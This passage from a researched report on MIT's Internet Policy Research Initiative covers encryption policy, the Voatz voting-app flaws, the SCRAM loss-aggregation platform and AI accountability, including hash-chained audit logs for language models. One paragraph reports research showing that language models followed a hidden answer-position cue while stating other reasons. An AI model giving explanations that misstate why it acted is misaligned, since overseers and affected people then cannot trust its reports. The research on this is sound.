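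The evidence of influence is somewhat better in Washington. Two House committees, including the one whose subcommittee heard from Weitzner, had set up an encryption working group. In December 2016 it concluded that any measure that weakens encryption works against the national interest. It also reported experts' belief that secure exceptional access was "exceedingly difficult and impractical, if not impossible". In a lecture, Weitzner (2024, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*) later quoted that passage as a sign of growing consensus. The working group's view is close to the report's own conclusion, so the report probably helped. The phrase "exceptional access" is weaker evidence, because the report took it from a 1996 National Academies study. Technology companies and other specialists were also making the same argument, so it would be too much to credit the report for Congress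 passing no mandate.

### Encryption policy since 2016

Australia followed Britain in 2018 with a law that prohibits "systemic" vulnerabilities but makes it a crime to disclose an order. Parliament passed the law despite a letter from experts, sent by IPRI, warning that it could endanger several public checks on software. One of these is a log of the keys that a messaging service assigns to its users, which could help people notice if a company had secretly added a key for someone else. A secret order to add such a key would conflict with the log.

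In November 2024 US agencies confirmed that Chinese state hackers had broken into American telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. This was the kind of attack the 2015 report had warned about. The following month the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised senior officials and others at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

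The British government reportedly ordered Apple in January 2025 to provide access to cloud backups that only customers could decrypt. Apple stopped offering that protection to new British users in February. The US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users. The European Commission planned a technology roadmap for 2026 that would look for ways to give police access while protecting cybersecurity. *Keys Under Doormats* had questioned whether anyone could build such a design, and governments were still looking for one in 2026.

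### The Voatz app

In February 2020, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, in *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, similarly tested the claims of Voatz, whose phone app West Virginia had offered to some voters, mainly overseas, in the 2018 federal elections. The company said that a blockchain, a shared record designed to resist tampering, protected the votes, but it declined to publish a formal description of the system. The researchers took apart the Android app, wrote their own version of the server from what they learned, and ran mock elections without contacting Voatz's servers. They found that attackers who controlled a voter's phone or the company's server could read, block or change a vote, and that someone watching the network could potentially learn it. Free Speech For People (2020), a campaign group, wrote that CISA found the research credible and put the team in touch with Voatz.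 The company objected that the researchers had used an old version of the app and had never tested the real servers. The lack of access to the real servers was a limitation, but the researchers had allowed for it by assuming that the blockchain was secure. Their attack on the server still worked because it changed votes before they reached the blockchain. In March, Trail of Bits, a security firm with access to the company's code, confirmed the vulnerabilities in *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020). West Virginia dropped Voatz for its 2020 primary and chose another online voting system.

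### SCRAM: computing losses that firms keep secret

By 2024, Weitzner was presenting the encryption debate as a problem of measurement. In his lecture, he listed questions that nobody could yet answer, including how much less secure a system becomes when it has exceptional access. Companies had a similar difficulty with their own defenses, because security spending is hard to judge without knowing which failures cost the most. He cited the head of Bank of America, who had said that cybersecurity was the only part of the company without a budget limit.

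Companies rarely share this information because it could damage their reputations or help competitors. An analyst quoted in TechBeacon's *How MIT's SCRAM could break the cyber-attack logjam* said it may also come out in a lawsuit. A trusted organization could collect the data, but hackers could break into that organization too. The platform that Lo and Vaikuntanathan proposed with their 2017 seed grant became SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement).

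SCRAM relies on secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their data to one another. The Belfer Center's *Black Hat, White Hat, Green Eyeshades* identifies the specific method as threshold homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. In a threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of the key, and in SCRAM every firm must use its share to unlock a result.

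As a simplified example, suppose three firms lost $2 million, $5 million and $1 million. Their secret key shares are 3, 5 and 4, which add up to a joint key of 12. To encrypt its loss, each firm picks a random number, multiplies it by 12 and adds the loss in millions. It sends the server both the random number and the result.

| Firm | Secret loss | Random number sent | Encrypted loss sent |
|---|---|---|---|
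| A | 2 | 10 | 122 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 245 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 85 |
| Server's sum | | 37 | 452 |

The server adds up the last two columns and returns 37 and 452. Each firm multiplies 37 by its own key share, giving 111, 185 and 148, which add up to 444. Subtracting 444 from 452 leaves 8, so the firms lost $8 million in total, and nobody had to decrypt any single firm's loss. With numbers this simple, anyone who knew the joint key could undo the encryption. A real system replaces the multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but, as far as cryptographers know, infeasible to reverse. The joint key then lets firms encrypt their data without letting anyone decrypt it.

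### The pilot study

de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *SCRAM*, tested the platform with six large companies. They measured how many of the companies had adopted each of 171 security measures, and linked the losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* gave slightly different counts, seven companies and 50 incidents, and said the companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue.

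The three largest total losses, each above $1 million, came from failures to stop malware, to block communication over unauthorized ports (the numbered channels through which computers exchange data), and to manage the logs that record activity on a system. Every firm said it already blocked unauthorized ports. Weitzner concluded that companies should not neglect common defenses in favor of new ones.

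That advice is sensible, but the firms may also have overstated how well their defenses worked. They supplied their own data, and the encryption that protected their answers also kept the researchers from checking them. Information accountability, by contrast, depends on records that someone can inspect. The sample was also small. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, the researchers chose companies with sophisticated security, and the data covered only two years. With 49 incidents spread over 171 measures, a single expensive attack could change the ranking. Reynolds told MIT News that the team would need at least 70 or 80 companies to put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defense failing.

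### What a total can reveal

Even when the encryption works perfectly, the result can reveal the data behind it. In the toy example, firm A can subtract its own loss from the total and learn that B and C lost $6 million between them. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's loss exactly. The pilot had a similar problem. Once the researchers reported that every firm claimed to block unauthorized ports, anyone who knew that a company had taken part also knew its answer.

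Two MIT theses examined this weakness. Weitzner and Reynolds supervised the first, Pence's *Beyond Cryptography* (2022), which studied simple counts, such as the number of firms that use a given defense. Differential privacy would protect individual answers by adding random noise, but with so few firms the noise could easily obscure the result. Pence instead proposed "deniable privacy", designed for small groups whose results can tolerate little noise.

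Two years later, Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* showed that the problem affected the platform's results more generally. He used linear programming, a method for finding values that fit many constraints at once, and found that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants. One of his remedies turns a numerical answer into yes-or-no questions and randomly changes some of the replies, so that no reply is certain to be true. The other remedy puts similar values into groups and reports only summaries of each group. Both make the results less exact, so small groups of firms still have to choose between precision and privacy.

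### From measurement to a legal standard

The group later used SCRAM to survey municipalities and had 84 responses by June 2022. The sample was much larger, but doubts about self-reported data remained. In Weitzner's slides, adoption of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, was 72 percent in the MIT survey and 24 percent in an insurance survey. Weitzner warns in the slides that the surveys used different methods and are not directly comparable. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter for policy based on such figures.

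Weitzner wants to base policy on estimates of cyberattack losses. His model multiplies the yearly probability of an incident by the average loss and by a factor that compares an organization's defenses with those of its peers. For a municipality with average security, a probability of 0.016 and a loss of $157,688 give an expected cost of about $2,523 a year. If its security is 30 percent worse than average, the factor rises to 4.75 and the expected cost to about $12,000.

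Under his proposal, an organization that had set aside enough money for its expected risk and for a loss of the forecast size would have met its duty of security and would be protected from liability. The average municipality would have to be ready to cover a loss of $157,688. This would give courts and companies a clearer standard than "reasonable" security, which could change as attacks changed. But it would also make errors in the data more serious. If firms underreported their losses, the standard would be too low, and people harmed by a breach could lose the right to compensation from an organization that had met it. The proposal requires a "validated" method, and surveys would be difficult to validate if nobody can inspect the individual answers.

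## AI accountability: explanation, records and consequences

AI systems are also hard to check, because even their developers often cannot say why a system produced a particular result. AI accountability means requiring the people who build or use such a system to explain what it does and face consequences for harm. Researchers connected to IPRI have studied how machines can generate explanations of their results, and IPRI has brought officials and engineers together to discuss how governments should regulate AI.

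### What makes someone accountable

A bank is accountable for a lending decision only if a rejected borrower can challenge it or someone can make the bank correct it. People often use "accountability" to mean transparency or explanation, but a bank can publish how its lending model works, or tell the borrower which facts counted against her, without meeting either condition.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses a definition from research on government. Someone is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an electorate, if the forum can demand information about their actions, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which made the English king answer to 25 elected barons in 1215. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and claim redress, and the 25 could enforce the charter "with all their might", meaning by military force. Kun argues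 that accountability requires a sanction, since a powerful actor could otherwise ignore the forum's questions. For AI, he sees sanctions as a way to get developers to change the system so that it does less harm in future.

This is stricter than the 2011 definition by Feigenbaum, Weitzner and others, which required a chance of punishment but no questioning. Kun's version suits AI better, because a company that pays a fine without explaining what went wrong may not fix the fault. In practice the sanction has to fall on a person or an organization, because fining a program would achieve nothing, though Kun sometimes writes as if the AI system itself should answer to a forum.

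Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor, was the main author of a March 2024 report on AI accountability by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024), she said one aim was to clarify that accountability "only occurs when there are consequences for choices". She thought developers should be accountable to the companies that deploy their systems, and those companies to their users. She thought people who never chose the system, such as job applicants, were also entitled to accountability.

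Goodman also explained that an audit may not be enough where no agreed standard exists, because a company can then set its own acceptable level of risk and the auditor can check only whether the company kept to it. So it matters who writes the standard, as well as who does the audit, which the 2008 paper on information accountability left open.

### Research on machine explanation

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) surveys ways to explain deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. The paper lists CSAIL, not IPRI, as its affiliation, but two co-authors connect it to the initiative. Lalana Kagal is one of IPRI's leads, and Michael Specter later examined the Voatz app with Weitzner.

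Neural networks are hard to explain partly because they are so large. ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, had about 50 million learned numbers and used about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A list of all those operations would be accurate, but nobody could use it as an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues therefore judged explanations by their interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the explanation, and completeness is how accurately it describes the system, so that someone could predict what the system would do in other situations. Improving one usually worsens the other. They considered it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified explanation whose limits those people could not understand, and wanted systems to offer more detailed explanations too.

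They sorted the existing methods by what each one explains.

| What the method explains | Example | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Why an input led to an output | Vary the input slightly many times, then fit a simple model to the results | Compare the simple model's answers with the original's |
| What information the network holds | Find out which objects or textures a single neuron responds to | Train a network to rely on a known false cue and see whether the method finds it |
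| Its own decision, in a system built to explain itself | The network writes a sentence beginning with "because" | Ask people whether the explanation is reasonable and helps them predict the system |

In one test of the second kind, researchers trained versions of a network on pictures with captions printed across them, varying how often the caption correctly named the object. A good method should show which versions relied on the caption instead of the pictured object.

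Gilpin and colleagues found that the field had no standard way of evaluating explanations, and that researchers working on one type of method paid little attention to the others. Systems that explain themselves were especially hard to judge, because a strange explanation could mean that the decision was bad or only that it was badly explained, and a sensible explanation could hide an unreasonable rule. One system they reviewed, which answered questions about images, generated its explanation after making its decision.

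Language models made this problem more pressing because they can write a plausible reason for almost anything. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always the first option. The models tended to follow the pattern but gave other reasons for their choices. The 2018 survey found the fewest methods for studying what networks hold internally, but this research has since reached ordinary users. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) describes an interface that shows people some of what is inside a chatbot's network before it responds. That work comes from the MIT Media Lab, not IPRI.

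The completeness of an explanation matters more for accountability than in everyday use, because a court needs to know whether the reason given was the real one, while a customer may be satisfied if it sounds right.

### The AI Policy Congress

On January 15, 2019, IPRI and the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a university AI research program, hosted the first MIT AI Policy Congress. It had seven panels and 25 speakers, including two former White House chiefs of staff, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*. The panels covered transportation, labor, health care, criminal justice, national security, international policy and AI governance in general.

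The health care panel led to a debate about privacy. Regina Barzilay of MIT, who uses machine learning to detect breast cancer in mammograms, wanted access to more data and tests across different populations. Tom Price, a former US health secretary, said that removing patients' identities from the data was the key to progress. MIT researchers in the audience replied that patient data was virtually impossible to anonymize completely. Weitzner proposed agreeing on "the permissible uses and the impermissible uses" of the data and taking accountability seriously, which applied the 2008 argument to medical AI.

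Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, addressed the fear that insurers would refuse to cover people who an AI system predicted would fall ill. He thought the best solution was to stop insurers from denying care because of existing conditions, as the Affordable Care Act does. This is a good example of a rule about use, because a regulator can enforce it without understanding the insurer's model.

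Other speakers were more concerned with whether the technology worked. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts chapter warned that "junk science" had already got into tools sold to police. Daniela Rus of CSAIL said drivers took about nine seconds to take over from a self-driving car, a serious problem for designs that rely on a human in an emergency. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had found no occupation in which machine learning could do every task, and he expected it to remain narrow for several years. His assessment was based on the systems of 2019 and is a poor guide to those of 2026.

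R. David Edelman of IPRI ended by asking whether "AI governance" was the right frame. Medicine, transport and criminal justice each have their own body of law, and he thought all governance might soon involve AI in some way.

### IPRI and the OECD AI Principles

The congress took place alongside a two-day OECD meeting at MIT. OECD experts also attended a half-day class where they trained and tested a neural network under Hal Abelson's guidance. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*, members of the OECD's expert group on AI presented their draft principles to the audience and planned to release a final version in Dubai the next month.

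The dates limit how much IPRI could have contributed through these events. AISIS's *Outcomes of the Policy Session* (2019), a set of slides from a conference in Mexico City, shows that the expert group worked from September 2018 to February 2019. When the experts came to MIT, they had been working for about four months and already had a draft. Consultations across the OECD followed the group's work, and 42 governments, including all 36 OECD members, adopted the principles in May. The G20 based its AI principles on them in June.

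IPRI's documented role was to host the events, teach some of the experts how machine learning works and give them an audience for their draft. MIT CSAIL fairly describes this as MIT having "facilitated international engagement". The discussions may have changed the draft in its last weeks, and officials who have trained a neural network may write better rules about the technology. But neither MIT account identifies a sentence that changed, so the wording and the governments' decision to adopt it cannot be attributed to IPRI.

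Under the accountability principle, those who develop or operate AI systems are answerable for their proper functioning, according to their roles and the context. A revision in May 2024 moved traceability, meaning records of a system's data, processes and decisions, from the principle on safety to the one on accountability, which brought the text closer to the 2008 paper. By then US government guidance and the European Union's AI Act also called for such records, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the paper influenced the revision. The principles are not legally binding, and no forum can punish a company for ignoring them, so they do not create accountability by Kun's definition.

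### A thin record on generative AI

IPRI and Weitzner have said much less publicly about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code) than about privacy or encryption. Weitzner's 2026 course covers language models, but its outline is not a policy proposal. MIT published several policy briefs on AI governance in late 2023, but they came from an ad hoc university committee and do not represent an IPRI position.

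The main document is the set of recommendations that IPRI helped CSAIL write in 2025, which *CSAIL Responses to OSTP* presents as a response to the White House science office. CSAIL made them on behalf of the whole laboratory, so they do not show which ideas were Weitzner's. CSAIL argues for more basic research funding because AI is still at an early stage. It also counts stable laws among the country's advantages, which fits its advice to apply existing laws to AI.

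Edelman's question in 2019 suggested the same approach, which is sound because a company that deceives its customers breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Goodman made the same point about the Federal Trade Commission, which polices such deception, but added that the opacity of AI systems can make violations hard to detect. Her report therefore recommended support for audits, a pool of government experts who could help different agencies, and possibly a database of AI failures. If she is right, enforcers will need this kind of help for existing laws to work.

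*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that over the past decade policymakers designed their rules around predictive AI, such as a program that scores loan applicants. This creates a difficulty because generative AI differs in how companies train it, what it produces and how many firms handle it before it reaches a user. Unlike the developer of a loan-scoring program, the developer of a general chatbot cannot list its uses in advance. Even so, the paper recommends that regulation target uses and their impact, which is close to what Weitzner has argued about data since 2008.

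### A language model guesses a secret

That idea suits language models well, as a new version of the Alice story from the 2008 paper can show. Suppose Alice has never mentioned her child's illness online, but has posted publicly about hospital parking, a special diet and sleepless nights. An employer gives these posts to a chatbot and asks how dependable she would be. The chatbot infers that her child is seriously ill and rates her low, and she does not get the job. The example is realistic, since Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer traits such as income and location from people's public posts.

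Access control cannot help Alice, because she published the posts herself and no database contained the diagnosis. Under the 2008 approach, the employer's use of the guess is still a wrong, but someone would have to prove that use from the records.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes what those records should contain. Its audit trail is a chronological log that covers a model from its training data to its daily operation. The log includes the model version in use, its settings and standing instructions, and any safety filters. It also records human decisions, such as who approved a launch, for what purpose, and who waived a normal check. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that companies could add such logging to common tools with little extra code.

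The log uses hashes to make tampering visible. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data changes the code. Each entry's hash covers both that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits the third entry in a log of ten, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to the fourth entry, so every later hash must be recalculated too. A person who controls the whole file could do this, or could delete the newest entries and leave a shorter log that looks valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services as stronger protection, though these also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

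In Alice's case, the log would show when the employer's system sent a request and which version of the model answered. To protect privacy, the prototype stores only hashes of the request and the answer, plus an optional short preview. An auditor could use the hashes to check whether a transcript from the employer was genuine, but not to recover the guess about Alice's child. A separate log with stricter access might hold the full text, but if the employer had asked only for a score out of ten, the answer might be "4", with no mention of illness.

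Weitzner's 2008 system had a similar weakness, because it could detect discrimination only if the log recorded health as the reason. With a language model, the reason may not exist in readable form. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

An investigator could test for the cause by submitting Alice's posts many times with and without the references to the hospital and comparing the scores. Researchers modeled such tests on an older method that Kun describes, in which two people who are alike except for a trait such as ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers see whether he treats them differently. The audit trail would be most useful here because it identifies the model and settings that the experiment must use. The experiment would not work if the developer had since deleted that version of the model.

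Keeping full transcripts would make the investigation easier, but each one would contain another copy of the guess about Alice's child. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to prefer technical details to raw text in their logs and to record who reads those logs.

### Who would answer to Alice?

Alice's complaint would be mainly against the employer, which made the decision and is subject to employment law. The firm that sold the hiring tool and the developer of the model may share the blame. As Goodman pointed out, developers often sell models without knowing how customers will use them. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies exchange signed references to one another's logs, so that an auditor could follow events from one firm to the next without seeing trade secrets. The linked logs could establish what each firm did, but the law would still have to determine which of them, if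 any, is liable to Alice.

The use-based approach works less well when a curious neighbor asks, because no employer or lender makes a decision and Alice may never learn why people are talking about her family. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests, but that would limit access to the inference, the kind of control that the 2008 paper argued for relying on less.

*Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, gives a broader reason to doubt that records are enough. It calls transparency necessary but a half measure, because transparency does not put things right when they go wrong. Alice, for example, could receive a complete audit trail and still have no right to sue. Drawing on work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, the paper also points out that seeing inside a system does not give anyone the power to change it, that companies can bury a damaging fact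 under a mass of disclosures, and that individuals have to find and interpret the information themselves.

They want legal duties of loyalty and care toward the people whom AI systems affect, rules on design, bans on the most dangerous uses, and a right for individuals to sue. The legal scholar Daniel Solove similarly argues that giving people control over their data does not work and that the law should hold companies accountable, as it does makers of food and drugs, according to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026). This agrees with the 2008 paper's doubts about consent, but Solove also wants strict limits on how much data companies hold, while the paper concentrated on what they do with it.

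The objection applies more to the group's software than to its theory. The credit law that served as the 2008 paper's model includes penalties, but the programs Weitzner's group built only record and check how data is used. Hartzog and colleagues also warn against "magical thinking" about privacy technology, including the secure multiparty computation behind SCRAM. Such methods offer no protection if the calculation has a harmful purpose.

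It is still unclear whether records change behavior. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether people act differently when an audit is possible. The final report on Weitzner's accountable systems also left that question open.
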